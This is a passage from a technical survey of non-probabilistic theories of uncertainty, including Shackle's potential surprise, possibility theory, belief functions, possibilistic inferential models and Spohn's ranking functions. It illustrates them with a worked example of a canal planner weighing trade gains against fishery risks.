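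The two rules differ when an option has no losses. Suppose one project pays 10 or 100 and another pays 60 or 100, all with zero surprise. Both have a focus gain of 100 and no focus loss, so Shackle's rule ranks them equally, while Hurwicz's ranks the second higher unless α is 1.

They also treat remote disasters differently. Suppose the planner adds a fifth outcome, a loss of 1,000, and gives it a potential surprise of 0.97. Its ascendancy is only 30, so the collapse remains her focus loss and her choice doesn't change. Under Hurwicz's formula, the loss of 1,000 becomes the worst result, however hard it is to believe, so she needs an α above 10/11 to dig. Potential surprise has a clear advantage here because it lets her discount a disaster without giving it a probability.

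According to Zappia, critics such as Arrow and the statistician Herman Chernoff found Wald's and Hurwicz's criteria ad hoc because, unlike Savage's theory, they did not rest on a set of postulates about rational behaviour.

### Ellsberg's paradox and non-additive weights

Ellsberg's urn later gave economists a reason to develop rules with such a basis. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". In each comparison, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, people should therefore ignore yellow, so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". The conflict between this principle and people's choices is known as the Ellsberg paradox. Ellsberg tried such bets on colleagues at the RAND Corporation and in Harvard's economics department in the late 1950s,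 and many of them kept their choices even after reconsidering. He named Shackle among the writers who had inspired his criticism of Savage.

Schmeidler and his fellow economist Itzhak Gilboa developed a theory that allows these choices. They replace the probability of an event with a weight from 0 to 1. Widening an event can't lower its weight, but the weights don't have to be additive. Someone could give red a weight of 1/3, black 0.2, "black or yellow" 2/3 and "red or yellow" 0.5. If a winning bet pays 1 and a losing one pays 0, each bet is worth the weight of its winning event, so this person makes the typical choices.

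She lists an option's outcomes from best to worst. The decision weight of each outcome is the weight of getting that outcome or a better one, minus the weight of getting a better one. She multiplies each outcome's utility by its decision weight and adds the products. If the original weights are additive, the sum is the ordinary expected utility.

A simple version, which Alain Chateauneuf, Jürgen Eichberger and Simon Grant described in 2003 as choice "with the best and worst in mind", puts extra weight on the two extremes:

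value = (1 − δ) × expected utility + δ × [α × best + (1 − α) × worst]

The number δ, from 0 to 1, expresses how little the chooser trusts her probabilities. If it is 0, she maximises expected utility, and if it is 1, she follows Hurwicz. Suppose the planner uses the first version of the canal probabilities, with δ at 0.2 and α at 0.5. Digging is then worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × [0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−200)] = 8 − 10 = −2

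so she waits, although the expected utility is +10. The effective weights of the four outcomes are 0.34, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.18, instead of 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10.

With this formula, the planner still emphasises the extremes but also counts the outcomes in between. Raising the small gain from +20 to +65 adds 0.32 × 45 = 14.4 to the value of digging, whereas it added nothing under Shackle's rule. But she needs probabilities again, and she can't discount a remote disaster as she could with a grade of surprise. If she includes a loss of 1,000 with a probability of one in ten thousand, the value of digging falls from −2 to about −82.

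The simple version doesn't resolve the Ellsberg paradox either. It shrinks the probability of every uncertain event by the same factor and adds the same constant, so the events keep the same order as under ordinary probabilities. The more general theory does resolve it, because it can give less weight to black than to red without giving less to "black or yellow" than to "red or yellow".

### How close the relation is

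Basili and Zappia (2009) argue in *Shackle and modern decision theory* that Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory takes up the problem Shackle raised. *Probabilistic versus non-probabilistic decision making* (Basili and Zappia, 2003) had claimed that the two approaches share a few methodological statements and also use similar formal measures. The mathematician Glenn Shafer noticed in 1976 that Shackle's rules for potential surprise describe a kind of non-additive probability.

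This is convincing for the measures of uncertainty. If the planner subtracts each grade of surprise from 1, she gets a scale on which wider events never score lower and the scores aren't additive. Once she also sets the score of an impossible event to 0 and that of a certain event to 1, the scale meets all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's requirements. The choice rules are less alike. Kwak points out that decision theories with non-additive probabilities still add up contributions from all the outcomes, a step Shackle rejected. Basili and Zappia themselves describe the newer theory as an alternative to his qualitative measure.

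They also go too far in saying that it confirms that the strict Bayesian reliance on exact probabilities is "untenable". Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that someone can depart from Savage's axioms and still follow axioms of her own, but a follower of Savage can reply that she would do better to keep to his.

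## Possibility and necessity measures

If we subtract each grade of surprise from 1, we get a possibility measure, the notion that Zadeh proposed and that Dubois and Prade developed. A possibility distribution gives each outcome on a list a grade π from 0 to 1. Grade 0 means that the person rules the outcome out, and grade 1 means that nothing she knows counts against it. If the list is complete, at least one outcome must have grade 1. The possibility of a proposition, written Π, is the highest grade among the outcomes that would make it true, so "A or B" is as possible as the more possible of the two:

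Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

The necessity of a proposition is one minus the possibility of its opposite:

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

The possibility of A, Π(A), measures how well A fits what the person knows, and its necessity, N(A), measures how far her knowledge supports A. If y is Shackle's potential surprise on a scale from 0 to 1, then Π(A) = 1 − y(A) and N(A) = y(not A). N(A) is therefore the degree to which Shackle's planner believes A.

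For the canal, the surprise grades 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 become possibilities of 0.7, 1, 0.6 and 0.2. "Some harm" has possibility max(0.6, 0.2) = 0.6, so "no harm" has necessity 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

| Proposition | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain | 1 | 0.3 |
| Large gain | 0.7 | 0 |
| No harm (a gain of either size) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Some harm | 0.6 | 0 |
| Collapse | 0.2 | 0 |
| No collapse | 1 | 0.8 |

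The planner needs both columns, just as she needed both of Shackle's grades. A large gain and a collapse both have necessity 0, but she takes the large gain much more seriously. Possibility theory represents total ignorance by assigning every outcome a possibility of 1.

### Vague words, surprise and similar worlds

Zadeh started from vague language rather than from decisions. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, explain that he wanted to represent the information it conveys. Suppose we are told only that John is tall. If a height of 190 cm fits the word "tall" completely and a height of 175 cm fits it to degree 0.4, then it is possible to degree 0.4 that John is 175 cm tall.

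The philosopher David Lewis had a different purpose again. In 1973 he used comparative possibility to explain counterfactuals, such as "if the planner had dug the canal, the fisheries would have collapsed". He ordered possible worlds by how similar they are to the actual one. The sentence is true, on his account, if some world where she digs and the fisheries collapse is closer to ours than any world where she digs and they survive. If we count closer worlds as more possible, this becomes

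Π(dig and collapse) > Π(dig and no collapse)

Shackle's grades describe what a person can imagine happening, Zadeh's describe the meaning of a word, and Lewis's describe how alike two worlds are, regardless of what anyone knows about them. The grades share mathematics but aren't interchangeable. For example, a person who has met John's short parents might be astonished to learn that he is 190 cm tall, although that height fits "tall" perfectly.

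The three also need different scales. Lewis needs only an ordering, while other uses of possibility need numbers that can be multiplied. Dubois and Prade place Shackle's potential surprise on a numerical scale, but Spohn thought it was in effect ordinal. The choice of scale matters once the planner learns something new.

### Nested sets of evidence

We can also build the canal grades from evidence. In 1976 Shafer proposed belief functions, which distribute a total weight of 1 over sets of outcomes instead of single outcomes. The weight on a set represents evidence that the true outcome is in that set but that doesn't favour any member.

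Suppose an adviser is 30 percent confident of a small gain, 40 percent confident of a gain of some size, 80 percent confident that the fisheries won't collapse, and certain that the list is complete. Each set contains the one before it, and its weight is the confidence it adds:

| Set of outcomes | Confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| {s2} | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {s1, s2} | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| {s1, s2, s3} | 0.8 | 0.4 |
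| {s1, s2, s3, s4} | 1 | 0.2 |

The possibility of an outcome is the total weight of the sets that contain it. The large gain, s1, has possibility 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7. The small gain has 1, the decline 0.6 and the collapse 0.2. These values match the planner's grades. The necessity of a proposition is the total weight of the sets that lie wholly inside it. The sets inside "no harm" are {s2} and {s1, s2}, so its necessity is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

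Dubois and Prade describe the weight of 0.1 on {s1, s2} as the probability that the adviser knows only that the outcome is in that set, which is different from the probability of a gain.

This method gives a possibility measure only because the sets are nested. Suppose instead that two equally good advisers disagree, so half the weight is on a large gain and half on a collapse. Neither outcome then has a grade above 0.5, but in a possibility distribution some outcome must have grade 1. The same happens with a fair coin, where heads and tails each get 0.5. Possibility measures therefore suit evidence that points in one direction with varying precision. They can't represent conflicting evidence or known odds, but Shafer's general theory can, because it allows sets that aren't nested.

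### Possibility as upper probability

Another interpretation treats the grades as limits on probability. The planner admits every probability function that gives no proposition a probability above its possibility. Possibility is then her upper probability and necessity her lower probability. For the canal, this comes down to three limits:

- The probability of collapse is at most 0.2.
- The probability of some harm is at most 0.6.
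- The probability of anything other than a small gain is at most 0.7.

Both versions of the canal probabilities satisfy all three, as do infinitely many others.

This gives the grades a clearer meaning than a feeling of surprise does, but it also makes the maximum rule demanding. Take the twenty unrelated ways of harming the fisheries, each with a probability of 5 percent. If the planner gives each one a possibility of 0.05, the rule also gives "at least one of them" a possibility of 0.05. The probability of that event is about 64 percent, so her grades would not all be upper limits on probability. She must therefore allow for the combined risk when she chooses the grades, by giving at least one of the twenty a possibility of 0.64 or more.

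### Learning that an outcome is false

Suppose the planner learns that a small gain won't happen. The grades of the other outcomes are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, so she must raise at least one of them to 1. In *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic* (2025), Dubois and Prade give the two usual ways of doing this. Both start from the requirement that

Π(A and B) = Π(A given B) ⋆ Π(B)

where ⋆ means either "take the smaller number" or "multiply".

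If she takes the smaller number, the grade of a decline must satisfy min(x, 0.7) = 0.6, so x is 0.6. For a large gain, min(x, 0.7) = 0.7 holds for any x from 0.7 to 1. Shackle left this gap in his theory. Possibility theorists fill it with a convention, the principle of minimal specificity, which treats nothing as less possible than the information requires, so the large gain gets 1. If she multiplies instead, she divides each remaining grade by 0.7.

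| Outcome | Before | Ordinal rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1: large trade gain | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| s3: fisheries decline | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| s4: fisheries collapse | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.29 |

She now believes in a large gain to degree 0.4 under the ordinal rule, but only to degree 0.14 under the product rule. If the distances between grades are meaningful, the smaller figure looks more reasonable, because she previously thought a large gain only slightly more possible than a decline. If only the order of the grades is meaningful, she can't use the product rule.

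The nested sets support the product rule. The news eliminates the weight of 0.3 on {s2} and removes s2 from the other sets. That leaves 0.1 on {s1}, 0.4 on {s1, s3} and 0.2 on {s1, s3, s4}. Dividing these weights by their total of 0.7 gives the product-rule column.

On the upper-probability interpretation, however, the natural way to learn is to conditionalize every admissible probability function separately. One of these functions assigns probability 0.8 to a small gain and 0.2 to a collapse, so once the small gain is ruled out, it assigns probability 1 to a collapse. Other admissible functions then assign probability 1 to a large gain or to a decline. Each of the three remaining outcomes now has an upper probability of 1 and a lower probability of 0, so the planner knows nothing about which will happen. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin 2025) reports a related result for statistics,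 that someone who starts from complete ignorance and updates in this way never learns anything from data.

So the interpretation that gives the grades their clearest meaning justifies neither of the usual rules for revising them. A planner who uses the product rule needs another reason for it, such as the nested evidence.

### From probabilities to possibilities

Suppose another planner has good statistics and gives a small gain probability 0.5, a large gain 0.3, a decline 0.15 and a collapse 0.05. To convert these into possibilities, she gives each outcome the total probability of all the outcomes that are no more probable than it is:

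| Outcome | Probability | Possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 1 |
| Large gain | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5 |
| Decline | 0.15 | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2 |
| Collapse | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Under this conversion, no proposition has a probability above its possibility. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) shows that the conversion gives the tightest upper limits on probability among possibility measures that keep the outcomes in the same order.

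The conversion still loses a lot of information. The probability of a large gain was exactly 0.3, but the new grades allow anything from 0 to 0.5. With the canal payoffs, the expected utility of digging was 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 − 0.15 × 40 − 0.05 × 200 = 24. Across the probability functions that fit the new grades, it ranges from 0 to 60.

Even odds are lost, as they were on Shackle's scale, because four outcomes with a probability of 1/4 each all get possibility 1. Small risks can also look larger than they are. Suppose that the probability of no harm is 0.40 and that twenty mutually exclusive kinds of harm have a probability of 0.03 each. Each kind then gets possibility 0.60. That is the right upper limit on the probability of harm as a whole, but it makes each kind look like a serious prospect by itself.

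A simpler method is to divide every probability by the largest, but this can set the limits too low. Dubois and Prade give the example of probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which become 1, 1/3 and 1/3. The last two outcomes together have a possibility of 1/3 but a probability of 0.4.

The right conversion also depends on where the probabilities came from. If they are betting rates, the planner had to name exact prices even where her beliefs were vague. Dubois and Prade therefore look for the least informative weights on sets of outcomes that would lead her to the same bets, assuming she splits each weight evenly within its set. For the probabilities in the table, the weights are 0.2 on a small gain, 0.3 on the two gains together, 0.3 on everything but collapse, and 0.2 on all four outcomes. The resulting possibilities are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A collapse with probability 0.05 has possibility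 0.05 if the figure comes from frequencies and 0.2 if it comes from bets.

### Grades from experts

When there are no probabilities to convert, someone has to supply the grades. Experts often find it easier to say how sure they are of a few statements than to grade every possible outcome. Each statement limits the possibility of the outcomes that contradict it. If an expert is certain to degree 0.8 that the fisheries won't collapse, the possibility of a collapse is at most 0.2. If she is certain to degree 0.4 that there will be no harm, decline and collapse each have a possibility of at most 0.6. If she is certain to degree 0.3 that there will be a small gain, every other outcome has a possibility of at most 0.7. Giving each outcome the highest grade that all three statements allow reproduces the canal distribution.

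Experts can also give statistical facts. Suppose one expects the yearly fish catch after digging to average 100,000 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 10,000, but doesn't know the shape of the distribution. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every shape, the probability of a catch at least k standard deviations from the average is at most 1/k². A catch of 70,000 tonnes is three standard deviations from the average, so it gets a possibility of 1/9, or about 0.11. If the planner knew that the distribution was a bell curve, she could replace this limit with the actual probability of a catch that far from the average, which is only about 0.003.

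These methods turn knowledge into grades consistently, but they can't tell the planner whether the expert's 0.8 should have been 0.6.

Possibilistic logic, which Dubois and Prade have worked on for about forty years, is a method for drawing conclusions from such statements. A conclusion is as certain as the least certain premise in its proof. Suppose the planner is certain to degree 0.9 that the waters will mix, to degree 0.6 that predators will cross if the waters mix, and to degree 0.6 that the fisheries will suffer if predators cross. She can then conclude to degree 0.6 that the fisheries will suffer. If these numbers were minimum probabilities instead, with each "if A, then B" read as "not A or B", they would guarantee only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 = 0.1.

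The logic therefore has the same weakness as Shackle's rule for "and". In their survey, Dubois and Prade describe a fix that keeps the whole list of weights used in a proof, so that a proof with one weak premise can rank above one with several equally weak premises.

Contradictions cause another problem, the "drowning effect". Suppose the planner's notes contain "the fish will cope" at 0.7, "the fish won't cope" at 0.5 and "tolls will cover the costs" at 0.4. The notes contradict each other at level 0.5, so basic possibilistic logic discards everything at or below that level. It keeps the claim that the fish will cope but loses the claim about tolls, which is unrelated to the contradiction. Several methods can recover such claims, but they need more complicated rules.

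### Grades from data

Data can also supply grades. Suppose biologists put ten species from one sea into tanks of mixed water, and all ten survive. Assume that each species has the same chance θ of surviving and that the results are independent. The probability of ten survivals would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, if θ were 0.9, and about 0.03 if θ were 0.7.

The relative likelihood of a value of θ is the probability of the data under that value, divided by their highest probability under any value. Here the data have probability 1 when θ = 1, so the relative likelihood is θ¹⁰. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 for the best-fitting value, so it can serve as a possibility distribution.

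Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, extend this to a planner who already has grades for θ. She multiplies each grade by the likelihood and divides the results by the largest of them. They derive the rule in two ways: from a requirement that updating neither lose nor create information, and from axioms about combining earlier beliefs with evidence.

They also point out that if a set of grades doesn't come from a probability model, raising them all to the same power gives another legitimate set. The planner could square the canal grades, for example, and so treat the same information as stronger evidence. Data can't settle which power to use, because the weakest one allowed always scores best on the usual measure of fit. In their words, "one cannot learn how well one knows something". This supports the old complaint about Shackle's scale, because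 nothing in the planner's experience determines whether a collapse should get 0.2 or 0.04.

Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, apply the same updating rule to neural networks, which are often confidently wrong about inputs unlike their training data. Their network produces a possibility distribution over the probabilities of the different answers, so its output can show that it has little basis for any of them. They report that it matches or beats comparable methods on a range of benchmarks. These results are good evidence that the method is useful, but they don't establish a limit on how often it will go wrong elsewhere.

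### What the error guarantees cover

The statistician Ryan Martin does offer such a limit. His possibilistic inferential models start from the relative likelihood, which by itself, he notes, gives no apparent control over how often false hypotheses look well supported. He therefore adds a step. For each value of θ, he calculates how often data would fit that value as badly as the actual data do, or worse, if the value were true. This frequency becomes the possibility of θ:

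π(θ) = probability, if θ is true, that new data have a relative likelihood at θ no higher than the observed data have

Statisticians will recognise the possibility of a given θ as a p-value. In the tank experiment, ten survivals have a relative likelihood of 0.35 at θ = 0.9. The only other results that fit 0.9 at least as badly are seven or fewer survivals, which would occur about 7 percent of the time. Adding the 35 percent chance of ten survivals gives θ = 0.9 a possibility of about 0.42. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) works through the same case of ten successes in ten trials and finds that the values with possibility above 0.05 run from 0.733 to 1.

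Martin proves that, whatever the true value is, the chance that the method gives it a possibility of α or less is at most α. Several guarantees follow, for samples of any size:

- The values with possibility above 0.05 form a 95 percent confidence set, which means that the procedure captures the true value at least 95 percent of the time.
- A false hypothesis gets a necessity above 0.95 at most 5 percent of the time.
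- The chance that any true hypothesis at all gets a possibility of 0.05 or less is also at most 5 percent, even if someone picks the hypothesis after seeing the data.

Ordinary probabilities can't provide the same guarantee about false hypotheses when there is no genuine prior information. Balch, Martin and Ferson proved in 2019 that any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution will give some false hypotheses a high probability almost every time, a phenomenon they called false confidence.

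In a made-up example, two satellites collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and the tracking data measure their distance along one line with a standard deviation of 1,000 metres. If an analyst treats all distances as equally likely beforehand, her probability of a collision can never exceed about 0.8 percent, because the noise spreads the probability over thousands of metres. She is therefore more than 99 percent sure of a miss even when the satellites are heading straight for each other. If the measured distance is 500 metres, Martin's method gives a collision a possibility of about 0.62, since a distance near zero fits the data quite well. It gives a miss a necessity of only 0.38, because the many distances that count as misses can't add up to strong support.

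A Bayesian can reasonably reply that if nearly all satellites that pass through the region miss, and the analyst's prior reflects this, her 99 percent is correct on average. She will be wrong about most of the satellites that collide, but there will be very few of them. An operator who moved a satellite whenever Martin's method couldn't rule out a collision would also waste a lot of fuel. When the true distance is 1,000 metres, the method can't rule one out at the 5 percent level in about 83 percent of cases. Martin accepts that probabilities are appropriate when there is real prior information, but he objects to priors that analysts invent because they have none.

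Such invented priors affect the answer. Laplace's uniform prior gives an eleventh species a 11/12 chance of survival, or about 0.917, and Harold Jeffreys's prior, another standard "uninformative" one, gives about 0.955. Martin and colleagues get an estimate between the two without choosing a prior, though they admit the numerical differences are small.

The guarantees alone don't make a method useful, since one that always classifies everything as possible would satisfy them but be uninformative. Martin therefore also cites a theorem that, under standard conditions, his grades become as informative as the best conventional methods when samples are large. Some of his extensions, such as one that resamples the observed data instead of assuming a model, have guaranteed error rates only for large samples.

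For the canal, the main limit is the statistical model, because the guarantees assume that the analyst knows how probable each result would be if a given hypothesis were true. The tank experiment roughly meets this condition if the species are a fair sample, and the biologists need to run it only once. But it measures survival in tanks, and the planner has no model that connects a collapse of the fisheries with repeated observations. The guarantees therefore don't apply to her 0.2, which still depends on her own judgement or her adviser's.

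## Ranking functions and changes of belief

Wolfgang Spohn started from ordinary belief rather than from statistics or decisions. When people say they believe a shop is open, they mean they take it to be true, not that they are certain of it. Spohn calls this "plain belief" and wants a theory of it to meet two requirements. Someone who believes A and believes B should also believe "A and B", and people must be able to give up a belief when they learn something that conflicts with it. He argues that a theory can't meet both requirements if it equates belief with some level of probability.

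### The lottery paradox

Suppose that believing something means giving it a probability of at least 0.99. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999999 of losing, so a person believes of each ticket that it will lose. If she combines these beliefs, she believes that all the tickets will lose, but she knows that one must win. This is the lottery paradox. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery causes the same problem.

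A threshold of exactly 1 avoids the paradox, since the conjunction of two propositions with probability 1 also has probability 1. But a person with this threshold can never give up a belief by conditionalization. If P(A) = 1, then P(A and E) = P(E), so learning any E with positive probability gives A a new probability of P(E) / P(E) = 1. She would also have to be willing to bet her life on everything she believes.

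Another response is to drop the requirement that beliefs combine. Its supporters often cite the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in her book but also believes, knowing her own record, that the book contains a mistake. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, instead treat the requirement as basic. Some object that nobody can work out everything that follows from her beliefs. Spohn replies that probability theory idealises people just as much, because it requires them to give the same probability to all logically equivalent sentences. That is fair, but it doesn't resolve the preface paradox, because the author already sees that her beliefs about the individual statements imply that the book has no mistakes, and she cannot believe it.

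### Ranks

A ranking function gives each outcome a whole number that says how firmly a person disbelieves it. At least one outcome must have rank 0, which means that she doesn't disbelieve it at all. A proposition has the lowest rank among the outcomes that would make it true, so

rank(A or B) = min(rank(A), rank(B))

She believes A if "not A" has a rank above 0, and that rank is the firmness of her belief.

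Suppose the canal planner gives the large gain rank 1, the small gain 0, the decline 2 and the collapse 4. "Some harm" then has rank min(2, 4) = 2, so she believes with firmness 2 that digging won't harm the fisheries. She believes with firmness 1 that the gain will be small. If she raises the threshold and counts only a firmness above 1 as belief, she still believes that there will be no harm but suspends judgement about the size of the gain. At any threshold, if she believes A and believes B, she also believes "A and B", because its firmness is the lower of the two.

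In the lottery, the proposition that a given ticket will win has rank 0, just as it had zero potential surprise, so she doesn't believe that any particular ticket will lose. This avoids the contradiction, although many people would say they do believe their own ticket will lose.

So far, this is Shackle's theory with whole numbers. The main addition is a definition of the conditional rank:

rank(B given A) = rank(A and B) − rank(A)

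Given some harm, a decline has rank 2 − 2 = 0 and a collapse has rank 4 − 2 = 2. So if the planner learned only that there would be harm, she would expect a decline with firmness 2. The definition also gives a unique value in a case where Shackle's rule does not. If "collapse" and "collapse and bankruptcy" both have rank 4, the rank of bankruptcy given collapse is 4 − 4 = 0.

By rearranging the definition, we get a rule for "and": the rank of "A and B" is the rank of A plus the rank of B given A. A story of ten steps, each with rank 1 given the steps before it, therefore has rank 10. Under Shackle's rule, it was no harder to believe than its first step. The rule for "or" is unchanged, so the twenty small risks to the fisheries still don't combine into a larger one.

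Spohn (2009), in *A Survey of Ranking Theory*, derives the minimum rule from a requirement on conditional beliefs. A person should not disbelieve both a proposition and its negation on any condition she considers possible. Suppose the condition is that harm occurs, which means either a decline or a collapse. The planner can't disbelieve both on that condition, so at least one has conditional rank 0 and therefore the same rank as harm. The other can't have a lower rank, because conditional ranks are never negative. So the rank of harm is the smaller of the two ranks.

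This is a better argument for the rule than Shackle's, but it applies only to people who believe or disbelieve things outright. Someone who assigns only probabilities can consider both a decline and a collapse fairly improbable, given harm, without contradicting herself.

### Learning from a survey

A survey now finds that some species are already crossing between the two seas on the hulls of ships. The planner would find this quite surprising if digging were going to turn out well, and not at all surprising if it were going to harm the fisheries. She adds the rank of the finding, given each outcome, to the outcome's own rank:

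| Outcome of digging | Old rank | Rank of the finding given the outcome | Sum | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1: large trade gain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| s2: small gain | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| s3: fisheries decline | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| s4: fisheries collapse | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The smallest sum, 2, is the rank the finding had before the survey. Subtracting it from every sum gives the new ranks. Every outcome except the decline now has a rank of at least 1, so the planner believes with firmness 1 that the fisheries will decline. Before the survey, she believed with firmness 2 that there would be no harm.

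This is the ranking version of Bayes' theorem. It replaces multiplying probabilities with adding ranks, dividing with subtracting, and summing with taking the minimum.

Spohn introduced numbers because of a difficulty in belief revision theory, which philosophers and logicians developed from the late 1970s. That theory orders a person's beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up. If the planner orders every combination of outcome and survey result in this way, she can work out what to believe after one survey. But the theory doesn't give her a new ordering, so she doesn't know how to respond to the next survey. Updating ranks always produces new ranks, which she can use to respond to each later survey.

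### How firmly to accept the evidence

The calculation above treats the finding as beyond doubt. If the biologists had misidentified the species, the planner could never correct the mistake, because she would have ruled out "no crossing" for good. Spohn therefore lets her choose how firmly to accept the evidence. He assumes that the survey changes only her belief about whether species are crossing. It doesn't change what she believes on the condition that they are crossing, or on the condition that they aren't. If E is the finding and x the firmness with which she accepts it, then

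new rank(B) = min(rank(B given E), rank(B given not E) + x)

To use this rule, she also needs ranks for "no crossing". Suppose it has rank 0 given either gain and rank 1 given a decline or a collapse.

| Outcome | Rank given crossing | Rank given no crossing | New rank if x = 0 | New rank if x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1: large trade gain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s2: small gain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s3: fisheries decline | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
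| s4: fisheries collapse | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

At firmness 0, she has no opinion about whether species are crossing, and she can't decide between a small gain and a decline. At firmness 1, her ranks are already the same as if the finding were certain. A higher firmness changes nothing now but makes her belief harder to overturn later.

Spohn says he borrowed this rule entirely from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who in 1965 proposed the equivalent for probabilities. If an experience changes the probability of E to q, without making E certain, Jeffrey's rule gives

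new P(B) = P(B given E) × q + P(B given not E) × (1 − q)

Neither theory determines q or x. In Spohn's example, a person should accept that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle more firmly after reading an article by a famous zoologist than after reading a sensational newspaper, and more firmly still after seeing the tigers. The idea that evidence varies in strength is reasonable, but the planner still has to decide whether to assign her survey a 1 or a 5.

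Another problem with x is that it describes the planner's final opinion rather than the strength of the evidence. If three independent surveys each lead her to accept the crossing with firmness 1, the second and third change nothing. The computer scientist Prakash Shenoy proposed a version that measures evidence by how far it moves E relative to "not E". At the start, the crossing has rank 2 and "no crossing" has rank 0, so the planner needs evidence of strength 3 to believe in the crossing with firmness 1. Three independent surveys of strength 1 have the same total effect. After the first, the crossing has rank 1. After the second, she suspends judgement, and after the third, she believes in the crossing.

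Under Shenoy's version, the order in which the surveys arrive doesn't matter, and two equally strong findings that point in opposite directions cancel out. Many weak pieces of evidence can therefore add up to a firm belief, although a large number of small risks still can't amount to a large one.

### Shackle's maximum and Shafer's rule

Shackle and Spohn have the same rules for "not" and "or". For "and", Shackle considered the rule Spohn uses, which is to add the grades, but rejected it, in Spohn's view without a convincing reason. The rule would not have fitted Shackle's scale very well, because the scale runs from 0 to 1 and two unrelated hypotheses with grades 0.8 and 0.5 would have a combined grade of 1.3.

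Because no evidence can lower Shackle's maximum grade, Spohn at first avoided having a maximum. His later definition gives contradictions an infinite rank and allows other propositions to have it too, though he warns that repeated updating may then break down. A planner who wants to keep learning should therefore give a finite rank to every outcome she can describe. This is Cromwell's rule again, and a Bayesian can follow it just as easily by never using probability 0. Unlike the Bayesian, though, the planner can fully believe that an outcome won't happen and still be ready to change her mind.

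Glenn Shafer's belief functions offer another way to learn from uncertain evidence. The planner puts some weight on the set of outcomes that the evidence supports and the rest on the set of all outcomes. She then combines these weights with her earlier ones by a rule named after the statistician Arthur Dempster. She pairs each old set with each new one, multiplies their weights and assigns the product to the set of outcomes they share. If they share none, she discards the product. At the end, she rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1.

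In the canal example, the nested sets have weights of 0.3 on {s2}, 0.1 on {s1, s2}, 0.4 on {s1, s2, s3} and 0.2 on all four outcomes. If new evidence puts weight 0.5 on harm, {s3, s4}, combining it with these weights gives {s2} about 0.19 and {s3} 0.25. These two sets share no outcome, so the sets are no longer nested. The most possible outcome, a decline, now has a possibility of only 0.75, so every outcome is somewhat surprising, which Shackle's postulates forbid.

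Spohn concludes that his theory is not a special case of Shafer's, although their measures look alike before any learning. He is right, but this doesn't show that his way of learning is better. Shafer's weights show when the planner's old and new evidence conflict. With ranks, two equally strong and opposite findings leave her ranks unchanged, so she can't distinguish conflicting evidence from no evidence.

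### Infinitesimal probabilities

Ranks are also closely related to probabilities mathematically. An infinitesimal is a number greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Spohn shows that for any ranking function on a finite set of propositions, and any infinitesimal z, there is a probability function on which a proposition has rank n exactly when its probability is of the same order as zⁿ. The same probability function also matches conditional ranks to conditional probabilities in this way.

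For the canal, the small gain has a probability close to 1, and the large gain, the decline and the collapse have probabilities of order z, z² and z⁴. The probability of harm is the sum of the last two. Since z⁴ is negligible next to z², the sum is of order z², so harm has a rank of 2. Multiplying powers of z adds their exponents and dividing subtracts them, which explains the other two rules.

We can see how this works with an ordinary number, such as z = 1/10. Before the survey, the four outcomes are in the proportions 0.1, 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. The probabilities of the finding given these outcomes are 0.01, 0.001, 1 and 1. Multiplying each proportion by the corresponding probability gives 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.0001, and dividing by the total gives about 8, 8, 83 and 1 percent. The decline is now ten times as probable as either gain and a hundred times as probable as a collapse, which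 matches the new ranks of 1, 1, 0 and 2.

But with an ordinary z, the minimum rule is only approximate. Twenty independent risks of 1 percent each give an 18 percent chance that at least one happens, which is closer to rank 1 (10 percent) than to rank 2 (1 percent). If z is infinitesimal, twenty times z² is still of order z², so the rule is exact. But then no finite number of risks with rank 2 could matter as much as one risk with rank 1, which is hard to believe of the canal's risks.

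Writers differ on whether ranks are an alternative to probability or a coarse form of it. Rienstra (2017), in *RankPL*, calls ranking theory a "qualitative abstraction of probability theory", which is a natural way to use it in computing. Spohn considers it misleading to compare ranks with orders of magnitude of probability. If disbelief were an infinitesimal probability, people would be almost certain of everything they believed, which they aren't. He recommends developing the two theories separately and admits that he doesn't know how they are related.

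Spohn has also described a way to combine ranks and probabilities, in which each rank has its own ordinary probability function. The woman who expected only red and black balls could put those colours at rank 0 and all others at rank 1, with separate probabilities at each rank. If she drew a yellow ball, she could then use the probabilities at rank 1, even though she had given other colours no probability at rank 0. He accepts that this works formally but doesn't think it explains belief, because it again equates believing something with giving it probability 1.

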